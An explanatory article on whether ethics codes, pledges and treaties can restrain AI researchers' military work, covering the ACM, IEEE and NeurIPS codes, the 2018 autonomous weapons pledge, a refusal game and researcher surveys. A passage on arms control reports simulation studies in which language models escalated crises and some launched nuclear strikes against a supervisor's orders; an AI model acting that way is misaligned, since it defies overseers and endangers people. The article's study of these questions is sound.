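# Professional ethics codes for AI researchers and military uses of AI

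## Codes, pledges and the military uses of AI

Professional ethics codes for AI researchers are statements by professional bodies of how people who build AI should behave. Some researchers want these codes, along with public pledges and international conventions, to limit military uses of AI that they regard as harmful. People disagree about whether such norms can do that, and about which military uses are harmful. The usual comparison is with chemistry, a civilian science that produced weapons governments eventually banned. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, forbids states to make, hold or use chemical weapons. AI researchers drew the parallel in a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons. In the copy on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, they point out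 that chemists and biologists broadly supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. In a passage reprinted in The Conversation's *We must stop killer robots before they are built*, they add that most AI researchers, like most chemists, have no wish to build weapons. Neither passage credits a code of ethics with the ban, and the chemists' own Hague Ethical Guidelines date from 2015, long after it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) instead draws mainly on nuclear arms control, because it has the longest record of rival powers checking on each other.

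### Four kinds of commitment

Professional codes, pledges, employers' policies and treaties put very different pressure on those who have to keep them, though they are often grouped together. A professional code is a professional body's written statement of how its members should act, with or without penalties. A pledge is a public promise by a named person or organisation to do or not do something. An employer's policy is a rule that a company or university makes for its own staff and products. A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law.

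| | Whom it binds | Who can punish a breach | How one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional code | Members of the body | The body, at most by expulsion | Resign from the body |
| Pledge | Those who signed | Nobody, though critics can shame the signer | Usually no procedure |
| Employer's policy | The employer's staff | The employer, at most by dismissal | Staff quit; the employer rewrites the policy |
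| Treaty | States, and people through national law | Other states, and national courts | Only the state can withdraw |

The last column matters more than it may seem. The bylaws of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers let members resign by written notice (IEEE, 2022), and its code no longer applies to them once they leave. Staff who dislike an employer's policy have to find another job, while the company can change the text. Individuals cannot resign from a treaty, so a chemist in a country that has joined the CWC is bound by the criminal laws that the treaty requires the state to pass.

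No such treaty covers AI weapons. In November 2026 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN forum for the subject, met in Geneva and failed to open negotiations on legal rules. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether it will have legal force. The 128 countries will continue talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Apart from the general laws of war and any national laws, the only rules on AI weapons today are in codes, pledges and company policies.

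### From supply depots to autonomous weapons

Military uses of AI differ in how directly they contribute to killing. Logistics is the least direct, where software predicts when a truck engine will fail or works out how much fuel a base needs. Intelligence analysis is more direct, where software sorts satellite images or intercepted messages for people to act on. In target selection, software proposes people or places to attack and a human decides whether to attack them. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks people without a human deciding on each attack.

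*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports on interviews with staff of commercial AI firms about working for the US Department of Defense. Interviewees used the word "ethics" without agreeing on what it meant. Most of those who offered a definition described a spectrum from commercial applications to lethal effects, and were less troubled by more benign effects. Several thought that keeping humans in control could make even the harmful end acceptable. One interviewee from a large firm would probably not build things of "a uniquely military capability". That criterion differs from lethality, since it would exclude a nonlethal supply system that only an army could use but allow an ordinary commercial image classifier, which can help to pick a target. None of the interviewees called ethics an absolute deal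 breaker.

Workers may also consider how closely their own job is connected to a military contract. The questionnaire for *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computer science students in Canada and the United States look for jobs, offers four attitudes to military work. Students can choose to have no concern about it, to refuse to join a team that supplies the military directly, to refuse to join one that might do so indirectly, or to refuse to work for any company with military contracts. Students who choose either of the middle two options are still willing to work elsewhere in the same company. Two students equally opposed to autonomous weapons could give different answers because they disagree about how much their colleagues' projects should concern them.

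Military equipment can also be autonomous without being designed to kill, like a driverless supply truck, or lethal without being autonomous, like a rifle. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, treats lethality and autonomy separately. It was designed to test whether people who reject lethal autonomy on principle are less supportive of military AI of every sort. Its hypothesis was that the link would be strongest where lethal force and full autonomy coincide.

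In practice the categories overlap. Fujimoto and Benz describe the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, a plan to connect information and forces across every branch of the military. The strategy has three pillars: sense, make sense, and act. AI belongs mostly in the second, where it sorts and analyses incoming information so that a commander can decide faster. This counts as intelligence analysis, but its purpose is to inform a decision about what to do next, which may be whom to strike. Fujimoto and Benz add that defence contractors have already built command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Some of these contractors have partnered with AI companies to put frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to military use.

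A researcher who works on such a model can contribute to all these uses. Suppose she makes a language model better at extracting facts from long, untidy documents. A supply officer can apply the improvement to maintenance logs, an analyst to intercepted messages, and a targeting team to files on named individuals. Her work is the same in each case, and she may never learn how it was used. This is an unusually clear example of dual use, the property of knowledge or goods that serve both peaceful and military or harmful ends.

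In their ethics guidelines, the editors of TMLR, a machine learning journal, acknowledge that most papers concern general-purpose methods and that real-world effects often build up over many papers, making them hard to attribute to any one. The organisers of the AI for Peace workshop, a meeting for AI researchers, complain that research is used in military and surveillance systems without its authors' knowledge or consent.

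Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, try to put the problem into a formula. Researchers, universities, funders, technology transfer offices and procurement officials each hold a piece of the decision, and none has both the authority and the duty to stop it. If *n* actors share responsibility equally, and each of the others cooperates with probability α, then the share that anyone can effectively enforce against a single actor is

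ρ(*n*) = α^(*n*−1) / *n*.

With their default values of six actors and α = 0.95, ρ is about 0.13. These values are assumptions, and most of the drop comes from dividing by six, not from failures to cooperate. The equal split is the weak point, because a company that signs a defence contract does so knowingly and carries far more of the responsibility than someone who published an optimisation method five years earlier. Still, the formula shows why it is hard to identify the right person to address with a rule for individual researchers.

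### What researchers have promised about weapons

The plainest promise is the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). Its signers call on governments to pass laws against lethal autonomous weapons and promise, until such laws exist, to "neither participate in nor support" the "development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced the pledge at a large AI conference in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. By then, more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed, according to *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). They included Google DeepMind, University College London, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In August 2026 the counter on the pledge's page stood at 5,218, about double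 the number at launch. Some of the same people had signed earlier letters, but The Next Web's *DeepMind, Skype, and Tesla founders pledge never to build killer robots* (2018) noted that this was the first time they had individually promised not to develop the weapons.

The pledge's preamble describes lethal autonomous weapons in passing as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention", but the pledge has no definitions section. Conn gives a more exact definition in the announcement, where the term covers weapons that identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision to use lethal force. The term excludes the drones of 2018, which humans controlled, and systems that only defend against other weapons.

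The pledge is narrow. It doesn't cover logistics, intelligence analysis or target selection with human approval, so a signer can build software that gives an officer a list of people to kill without breaking it. One advantage of this narrowness is that both pacifists and people who are happy to work with armies can sign. The bigger problem is that the word "support" is vague. Google, whose DeepMind laboratory signed as an organisation, has since competed for and carried out Defense Department contracts, and whether that work supports lethal autonomous weapons depends on how the department uses the products.

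The code of ethics of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, is unusual among the field's professional texts in mentioning weapons. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, by Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, presents it as the result of several years' work on guidelines for submissions, and the *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* describe it as a minimal standard for every paper. It applies to authors who submit work and to members of the programme and organising committees. In the section on safety, NeurIPS tells contributors to consider foreseeable ways their technology could injure or kill people, and refuses research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems".

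Almost every term in that clause needs interpretation, and the code offers none. A paper on detecting vehicles in aerial photographs has object detection as its primary goal, regardless of who funded it. "Lethality" is also hard to interpret, because a more accurate missile is more likely to kill the person it is aimed at but may kill fewer bystanders. Supporters of military AI would say that sparing bystanders is the point of the research. The clause also covers only work presented at the conference, where a weapons laboratory has little need to publish. The code has had some influence beyond NeurIPS, as the organisers of ICML, another major conference, adapted their own guidelines from it. In ICML's *Research Ethics*, they expect authors to make a reasonable effort to identify and discuss the risks of their work.

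The codes of the two big professional societies apply much more widely but have no rule on weapons. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) wrote its code for all computing professionals, including students, but requires only its members to commit to it. The closest it comes to a weapons rule is Principle 1.2, "Avoid harm". Under this principle, those responsible for a system that is intended to cause harm must ensure that the harm is "ethically justified" and minimize it. The principle provides no test for whether harm is justified and leaves that judgment to the people building the system.

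Critics soon noticed this. *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, a commentary on the revision, criticises the principle mainly for condoning intentional harm too broadly and for not obliging anyone to seek justification from outside. The objection is a good one, because an engineer who believes in a project can decide alone that its harm is justified. But a flat ban on intentional harm would have put every member who works on any weapon in breach, including those who build air defences for a country under attack, and ACM could hardly have enforced it. The previous code, from 1992, had not produced agreement either. When the computer scientist Moshe Vardi called one proposed ethical line on autonomous weapons "fundamentally vague" in a 2015 editorial, a reader replied in a letter to Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, that the answer was readily available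 in the code.

*Automated Active Response Weaponry*, a worked example published by ACM, describes a fictional contractor, Q Industries, that makes bomb-disposal robots and drones that monitor crowds. When protesters damage the machines, Q responds with facial recognition, then with automated tear gas, pepper spray and acoustic weapons. After secret meetings with several governments, it agrees to develop lethal responses, including shooting known individuals. Several engineers resign and prepare to speak out, and Q sues them for breach of confidentiality.

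ACM concludes that the harm is not ethically justified and that Q has broken Principle 1.2, among others. It finds that the engineers are right to go public, but that the lawsuit is also justified and they must accept its consequences, because Principle 2.3 requires anyone who breaks a rule on ethical grounds to take responsibility for doing so. An engineer who reads the case for guidance therefore learns that she may speak out and may be sued for it, with no offer of help from ACM. The facts also make the judgement easy, because Q's machines threaten protesters and bystanders. The analysis relies on free speech and due process, which matter much less when the target is an enemy tank crew, so it leaves open how Principle 1.2 applies on a battlefield.

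IEEE's code is even vaguer about military work. Members agree to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", to disclose promptly anything that might endanger it, and to avoid unlawful conduct at work. Most military contracts are lawful. One clause forbids injuring others, but it refers to malicious actions, rumours and verbal or physical abuse, which suggests that it concerns conduct between colleagues rather than weapons. The code does not define "the public", so engineers can claim to follow it whether they conclude that a better weapon protects their fellow citizens or that it endangers foreign civilians.

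### Penalties

The pledge carries no penalty, and its page has no procedure for complaints or for withdrawing a name. NeurIPS organisers reserve the right to reject the presentation of work that violates the conference's code, so the harshest penalty for an author is losing a conference paper. There is no public record of a rejection under the code's weapons clause.

Under ACM's 2022 enforcement procedures, anyone may complain about a member, and the possible outcomes range from a letter of admonishment, through bans on attending conferences or publishing, to expulsion. If a contested case reaches the society's Council, at least three-fourths of all Council members must vote for a sanction, although a panel of three may hear the case instead. Members can appeal, now to a separate ACM Appeals Committee. Several features make the process a poor fit for weapons work. A complaint should normally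 arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation, but military projects can stay secret for years. Officials may decline any complaint, for instance when another organisation has a more substantial interest, as an employer or a defence ministry plausibly would. The procedures also apply only to members, so if Q Industries were real, ACM could discipline an executive who was a member, but not the company.

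Communications of the ACM reported in early 2023 that ACM had received only 5 to 10 complaints a year under its code since 2018, of which 2 to 5 were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. Complaints about publications, such as plagiarism, numbered about 100 a year. In June 2021 ACM's Council voted unanimously to revoke the membership of a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida, and ACM barred him from its publications until 2036. According to *Upholding ACM's Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, he had corrupted peer review at several conferences.

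IEEE members commit to its code when they join, according to IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee*, and the bylaws allow for censure, suspension and expulsion. IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a five-year suspension under the code's harassment provisions. No publicly known sanction by IEEE or ACM appears to concern military work. ACM keeps most of its proceedings confidential, so there could be a case that outsiders don't know about, but a secret penalty would not deter anyone else.

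Doctors and lawyers need a licence to practise, and if a board or a court withdraws it, they can no longer lawfully do the work. When ACM revised its code, it wanted to put computing workers on a par with such professions, which Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) lists as doctors, lawyers, educators, clergy and journalists. But nobody needs a licence to train a neural network. An expelled ACM member loses a membership and perhaps some places to publish, which could badly damage an academic career, but an engineer at a defence contractor could keep the same job. Licensing alone would not change that, because a licensing board needs a rule to apply, and neither the ACM code nor the IEEE code has one on weapons. In most countries, the board's powers also come from the state, which buys the weapons.

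## The case for a shared refusal

A code can matter without a licensing board to enforce it if enough people choose to follow it. Supporters of a shared refusal think AI researchers could do this for some weapons. Their first premise is that some weapons are wrong or too dangerous to build. The second is that people who knowingly help build them share responsibility for what happens. The third is that skilled researchers are scarce enough that a project suffers when they stay away. The fourth is that a public rule makes it easier for researchers to refuse and makes the work less respectable for those who continue. The first two premises, if true, give a researcher a reason to refuse even if refusing changes nothing. The last two explain why it might be worth refusing together.

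### Why some weapons should not be built

The philosopher John Forge takes the most sweeping position, a ban on all weapons research, which he reached gradually. In *The Morality of weapons research*, he argued that engineers have a professional duty not to provide the means to harm and that no weapon is inherently defensive, but he stopped short of an absolute rule. In *The Case Against Weapons Research* (2014), he rejected defence and deterrence, the usual justifications for designing weapons. He wanted a complete ban by the time of his exchange with Jai Galliott, who works on the ethics of military technology.

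In that exchange, *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), Forge starts from the principle that harming people is justified only if it prevents at least as much harm. He applies the same standard to providing the means to harm. People who make weapons during a war can sometimes meet it, because they know who will use the weapons and against whom. Forge accepts that Soviet factories were right to produce T-34 tanks to fight the Germans. But a design can be copied for decades, and Soviet forces used the same model of tank against the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian Revolution of 1956. A designer can't foresee all such uses, so Forge concludes that she never has good reason to believe that every use of her weapon will be justified.

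This argument is stronger for software than for tanks in one respect, since copying a trained model costs almost nothing. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer, which a rifle designer cannot do.

Galliott replies that AI could make weapons less harmful. For example, a missile could recognise a Red Cross symbol and abort an ordered strike. He thinks people who can build such safeguards have a duty to do so. Forge answers that people are blameworthy for providing the means to harm, but not for failing to prevent harm. Many people will find this distinction hard to accept. It implies that an engineer does nothing wrong by declining to design an air defence system that would have saved a city. It also implies that the Soviet Union was right to build the T-34 but that its designers were wrong to design it.

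A shared refusal requires only agreement that some weapons are bad enough to rule out, not acceptance of Forge's whole position. Autonomous weapons are the usual candidate. Dresp-Langley (2023), in *The weaponization of artificial intelligence*, argues that they all fail the principle of discrimination, which requires distinguishing combatants from civilians, because nobody can ensure that they will not harm civilians. That argument would also rule out artillery, since nobody can give such a guarantee for it either. Her points about scale and control are more persuasive. A swarm of tens of thousands of armed drones could kill as many people as a weapon of mass destruction with no human directing it, and criminals or terrorists might hack it. Victims might also struggle to establish who had attacked them, which could escalate a conflict by accident. Better target recognition would not remove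 these dangers.

Others would refuse much more. In June 2026 the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* called on companies and states to stop supplying AI for any part of the kill chain, including software that proposes targets for a human to approve. It argues that AI produces targets so quickly that human approval is becoming a formality. The 2018 pledge allows such software. Researchers who want a common rule would therefore have to settle whether human approval is enough to make it acceptable, and people who agree that autonomous weapons are wrong may still disagree about that.

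### Responsibility and the general-purpose model

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, argued in *The social conscience of scientists* (1999) that scientists are responsible for the likely consequences of their work. He rejected the idea that they merely discover things and leave society to decide what to do with them. He thought this view had perhaps been tenable when decades separated a discovery from its use and different people worked on each. But because applications can now follow immediately, often from the same people, he considered it immoral for scientists to disclaim this responsibility.

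Rotblat wanted science graduates to take a pledge. He recommended one from an American student group, in which they would promise not to use their education for "any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment". He considered this promise incompatible with a career in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though its wording would seem to rule out work on rifles too. He also wanted national academies to set up committees to examine proposed research for long-term harms, much as hospital committees review research on patients.

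The pledge clearly applies to an engineer who joins a team building an autonomous weapon. It is much less clear how it applies to a researcher who makes a language model better at extracting facts from documents, if a targeting team later uses the model. She never intended to harm anyone, so she has kept Rotblat's pledge. Whether she has met his broader standard depends on how likely the military use was when she did the work.

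Forge offers a more exact test, based on what an artefact is for. A rifle's primary purpose is to kill or injure. Stopping an attacker by threatening to shoot is a derivative purpose, because the threat works only if the rifle can kill. Holding a flower in the barrel is a secondary purpose, unrelated to what the designer had in mind. Forge always holds designers responsible for the primary purpose. If a terrorist drives a truck into a crowd, the truck's designer is not responsible, because killing is only a secondary purpose of trucks.

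By this test the researcher doesn't seem responsible, since nobody designed the language model to kill. But the comparison with the truck is imperfect, because the terrorist uses the truck for something other than its intended purpose, while the targeting team uses the model to extract facts from documents, which is the ability she improved. Forge also holds weapon designers responsible for particular killings in a conflict if they had reason to believe their weapon would be used in it. He doesn't extend this condition to general-purpose models, but if it applied to them, the researcher's responsibility would depend largely on what she knew.

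Many researchers now know a good deal about military uses of AI. The Association for Progressive Communications' signatories cite an NBC investigation into the US and Israeli attacks on Iran, which reported that Anthropic's language model Claude and the Maven Smart System, a military data platform, helped support the attacks. Someone who read that report and then improved Claude's analysis of documents could hardly call the model's military use unforeseeable, though a professor who published a general training method in 2018 could say that of the method much more plausibly.

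The researcher's knowledge doesn't make her as responsible as the engineer who builds the targeting software. Her contribution may be tiny, and she has no say over who buys the model. Galliott thinks that responsibility comes in degrees, which suits work done by large teams. Forge disagrees but allows for degrees of blame, so both could conclude that she deserves less blame than the engineer.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, avoid the language of blame. They borrow the scholar Michael Rothberg's idea of an "implicated subject", someone who contributes to a harmful system or benefits from it without having started it or controlling it. They think AI researchers are in this position and should use whatever influence they have to change the system. Their recommendations include turning down military money, even for basic research. They cite Widder and colleagues,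 who studied US Defense Department grant calls from 2007 to 2023 and concluded that the label "basic research" gives scientists moral cover while still drawing them into military aims. Some of the calls listed training students "for the defense workforce" as a criterion. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia accept that a tenured professor can refuse such money more easily than a junior researcher.

The idea of implication fits the hard case better than complicity does, but it is less useful for deciding what to refuse. A rule against improving document analysis would be absurd, because hospitals and courts need it too. A usable rule for this researcher would have to concern her employer's customers and contracts. For example, she might refuse to work for any company that sells its models for targeting. That is a much bigger commitment than declining to join one project, because she may have to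 give up her job to keep it.

### A code as an agreement

Rotblat quotes an appeal by Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, for scientists everywhere to stop developing weapons of mass destruction. Bethe believed that individuals could still influence events "by withholding their skills". But one person's refusal rarely makes much difference, so the effect of such an appeal depends on how many others respond.

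Michael Davis, a philosopher who specialises in engineering ethics, sees a professional code as an agreement among professionals. Members have more reason to follow it when they can expect their colleagues to do the same. The code also lets an engineer under pressure tell her manager that engineers do not do this, so she needn't present her refusal as a personal scruple. In his entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davis rejects the excuse that an engineer never promised to follow the code. The profession's answer is "You committed yourself to the code when you claimed to be an engineer." That reply is weaker in AI, where people can call themselves researchers without belonging to any professional body.

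A small game shows what an agreement could add. Suppose a weapons project needs eight specialists and only ten are able to do the work, so it stops if at least three refuse. A specialist who refuses loses 2, perhaps through lost pay or a missed promotion. If the project stops, each of the ten gains 5, whether or not they refused.

| Number refusing | Payoff to each refuser | Payoff to each of the others | Who would gain by switching |
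|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | Nobody |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | The refuser |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | Everyone |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | Nobody |
| 4 to 10 | 3 | 5 (if any remain) | Each refuser |

If nobody refuses, the situation is stable, because a lone refuser would lose 2 and the project would continue. It is also stable if exactly three refuse. Each refuser then has 5 − 2 = 3 and would fall to 0 by returning to work, because the project would have the eight specialists it needs. The other seven have 5 each and would fall to 3 by refusing too. With any other number of refusers, somebody would do better by switching.

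All ten are better off with three refusers than with none, but they may never reach three on their own. A specialist benefits from refusing only if exactly two others refuse, and she would have to think this more than 40% likely for her expected gain to exceed her loss, because 5 × 0.4 = 2. Suppose she knows nothing about her colleagues' plans and assumes that each of the nine will refuse independently with the same probability *p*. The chance that exactly two refuse is 36*p*²(1 − *p*)⁷, which is never more than about 31%. She therefore keeps working, and so does everyone else who reasons this way.

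A code can break the deadlock by giving people better evidence of what others will do. If two specialists have publicly committed to a code and a third believes they will keep to it, she gets 3 by joining them and 0 by staying at work. Her refusal stops the project, and none of the three then has a reason to go back to work on it.

The specialists still have a conflict of interest. Any of 120 possible groups of three could do the refusing, but each specialist would prefer to be one of the seven who get 5. A code that tells all ten to refuse doesn't solve this, since any one of them could return to work and get 5 while the project remained stopped. Such a code holds only if a member who breaks it loses more than 2, for example through a bad conscience or the contempt of colleagues. This is why supporters care about stigma. They can also appeal to fairness, because a specialist who breaks the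 code benefits from a stopped project while leaving her colleagues to make the sacrifice.

The game also shows that the number of refusals needed depends on how scarce the specialists are. If 20 people could do the work, 13 would have to refuse, and recruiting replacements from abroad could raise that number. If better software reduced the number of specialists needed from eight to four, seven of the original ten would have to refuse.

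*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reported that the US Defense Department was no longer the main funder or buyer of AI, and that industry led its development. That gave commercial researchers some leverage, though it has probably declined since, at least for ordinary engineers. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, told Fortune (2026) that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers and made it harder to organise, and that companies think AI may even be able to replace engineers. The few people who can lead the training of a frontier model may be in a stronger position.

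### What AI researchers say about military work

The game assumes that all ten specialists want the project to stop. If eight of them thought it protected their country, only two would be willing to refuse, and a code would achieve nothing. Surveys give some idea of how many AI researchers object to military work, though the most relevant ones are old.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The survey ran in September and October 2019, and 17% of those contacted responded. Each respondent saw two of three military applications, chosen at random, and said whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on them. For lethal autonomous weapons, 58% were strongly opposed, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and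 6% for military logistics.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the opponents what they would do if their own organisation took on the work. Of those who opposed research on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid working on them, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. This second group made up 31% of researchers overall. In the game, three refusals out of ten are just enough. But threatening to resign is easier than resigning, and saying in a questionnaire that you would do either is easier still.

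Aiken and colleagues found more willingness when they asked about military work in general. They surveyed 160 AI professionals at US companies between March and May 2020, with a response rate of 4%. They asked how respondents generally felt, from negative to positive, about joining an AI project "funded by a DOD grant or contract". Of the 140 who answered, 38% were positive, nearly 40% neutral and less than a quarter negative.

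The survey also included an experiment in which respondents each read about one of several possible contracts. Of the 21 who read about a project to predict extreme weather for US disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of the 19 who read about augmented-reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle. The percentages are rough because the groups were small, and a headset is very different from an autonomous weapon.

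Two other survey results bear on the claim that a public rule would stigmatise the work. Relatively few respondents chose negative reactions from peers as a compelling reason to avoid Pentagon projects, so a code would have had little existing stigma to build on in 2020. When Aiken and colleagues asked about the Defense Department's own new ethical principles for AI, over half of the 72 respondents reported no change in their willingness to work for the department, while nearly all the others became more willing. A code written by the department may therefore make recruitment easier.

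RAND, a US research institute, surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. According to ExecutiveGov (2022), at least a third of respondents from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Yet nearly 90% of participants thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that RAND's respondents were uniformly uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised.

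All three surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the spread of powerful language models, and opinions may have changed a lot since. At the time, researchers objected far more to machines killing without supervision than to working with armed forces. A code limited to autonomous weapons could have attracted many of them. Far fewer would have supported a code based on Forge's ban on all weapons research, or on Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia's belief that any killing is a profound and irreparable harm.

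A more recent survey is much larger but less direct. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024, with a response rate of 7.6%. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Two thirds thought the creators of AI systems should answer for what those systems do in the world. That supports the premise about responsibility, although some respondents may have been thinking of companies rather than themselves. When respondents were asked what worried them most, nearly a quarter of the answers concerned how other people use AI, for instance maliciously or uncritically. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence here of a "division of moral labour", the attitude Rotblat attacked, in which scientists answer for the research and society for its uses.

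O'Donovan and colleagues also asked how governments should change their funding for different areas of AI. Respondents were much less enthusiastic about military AI than about healthcare and education. But the survey's published results do not cover whether respondents would do military work themselves, and someone who would rather see public money go to hospitals might still accept a defence contract.

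## The case for treaties first and the case for taking part

Refusing military work can only work by depriving a government of people it needs. Some researchers and ethicists think AI specialists can contribute more by using their skills than by refusing. Supporters of treaties want them to do the technical work that would let states check on each other's weapons. Supporters of taking part want them to join defence projects and improve the results.

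### Treaties first

The case for putting treaties first is that professional codes don't bind states. Armies are not members of the ACM, and a defence ministry that wants a lethal autonomous weapon can ignore the NeurIPS code as long as someone will build it. On this view, only law binds a state, and law achieves little without verification, in which the parties to a treaty use declarations, inspections and analysis to check that others comply. Methods for verifying military AI hardly exist yet, and AI researchers are best placed to develop them.

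Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, argue that AI researchers must take a leading role, together with arms control specialists, in developing new arms control methods for military AI. They reason that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks in the past through agreements that benefited both adversaries. In their view, today's diplomacy and inspection techniques are not ready for military AI, whose dangers nobody has fully defined, but the risks are already serious enough to call for new methods. Their argument would have researchers put most of their effort into this work, though it does not count against codes or refusals.

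One of their nuclear examples is the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so experts developed a detector that could tell them apart by their neutron emissions. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to provide the same kind of help.

The nuclear record is less reassuring than they suggest. They quote two historians who say deterrence is hard to study because it succeeds when nothing happens, and arms control is hard to study for the same reason. All four nuclear treaties they name between Washington and Moscow have ended, most recently New START, which expired in February 2026. But the treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted about thirty years and eliminated a whole class of weapons.

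Fujimoto and Benz argue that present methods are not ready for AI, citing experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that if states used such models in military decisions today, nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement, because nobody can verify what a model will do in a crisis.

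That goes too far, because a treaty could forbid language models in nuclear command altogether. Inspectors would then have to find a model rather than predict its behaviour. They suggest something similar themselves, that each state might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, because fully autonomous systems could be more dangerous than enemy officers.

Most of the work proposed for AI researchers concerns verification. Researchers would define forbidden capabilities precisely enough for rival states to agree on them. They would work out which parts of a system, such as its code, training data or logs, inspectors could examine without learning military secrets. They would also test whether computing power predicts the dangers of military systems better than it predicts those of AI in general. If it does, states could agree to limit and monitor computing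 power. But computing power may well be a poor guide to the dangers of the weapons that worry people most, since software that recognises a person from a small drone needs little of it.

Fujimoto and Benz also want research on cooperation between adversaries, including simulated negotiations, and on the gradual loss of human control. Research on loss of control would try to identify the point where commanders still approve decisions but no longer really influence them, and find ways to notice the drift before then. As an example of work outside the laboratory, they cite the Pugwash Conferences, the meetings of scientists on nuclear arms with which Rotblat shared his Nobel Prize.

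Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the obstacles to a treaty. Transparency can expose a country's weaknesses to an enemy, and some critics think successful arms control can make war more likely by disturbing the balance of power. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because so much biological research is dual use, and Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder. They argue that these obstacles make the risks more urgent. That may be true, but it doesn't make a treaty more likely, and a researcher who accepts their argument still has to decide whether to take a job at a defence company if offered one.

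### Taking part

Antoine Bordes helped to run Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory before he left in 2023 to lead AI work at Helsing, a European defence company. In Helsing's announcement (2023), he called ethical military AI "a challenge that we as open societies must master". Russia's invasion of Ukraine was "a big driver" of his decision, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Former Meta AI Executive Bordes Joins European Defense Tech Firm*, and he warned against taking the survival of democracies for granted.

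If democracies need weapons to survive, it seems better that people who care about ethics help to design them. But Forge's objection about later uses applies to these designers too. In Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, Forge recounts that Mikhail Kalashnikov told The Times in 2006 he did not worry when people used his rifles for national liberation or defence, but was distressed when peaceful people were killed with them.

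Military ethicists add that AI could make war less cruel. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, in *Taming the Killer Robot*, published by the US Air Force's university, argue that military AI can make attacks more selective and accurate and make it easier to trace who was responsible. They have four objections to a ban on autonomous weapons:

- It would delay weapons that could spare civilians.
- It would stop researchers from collecting the data they need to make autonomous systems trustworthy, including civilian ones.
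- It would hold up talks on practical rules. Because civilian and military software are so similar, it would also end up covering either all autonomous technology or none.
- It would leave development to secret programmes and militias, which have less reason to discard unreliable weapons.

The last objection is the most serious, and treaty supporters can answer it only with good verification. Whether the claim about civilians holds depends on how armies use the extra accuracy. If a new system makes half as many mistakes per strike but leads armies to carry out twice as many strikes, it kills as many civilians as before.

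The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that commanders should not expose soldiers to lethal danger that the mission doesn't require, which he calls the principle of unnecessary risk. In a just war, this is a reason to use remotely piloted drones regardless of their accuracy, just as it is a reason to use tanks. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) draws on this principle. Opponents of autonomous weapons worry that governments will go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. In the exchange between Galliott and Forge, Galliott welcomes a version of this effect, because fear of casualties has kept states from intervening in humanitarian crises. If both sides are right about the effect, the question is which wars would become more common.

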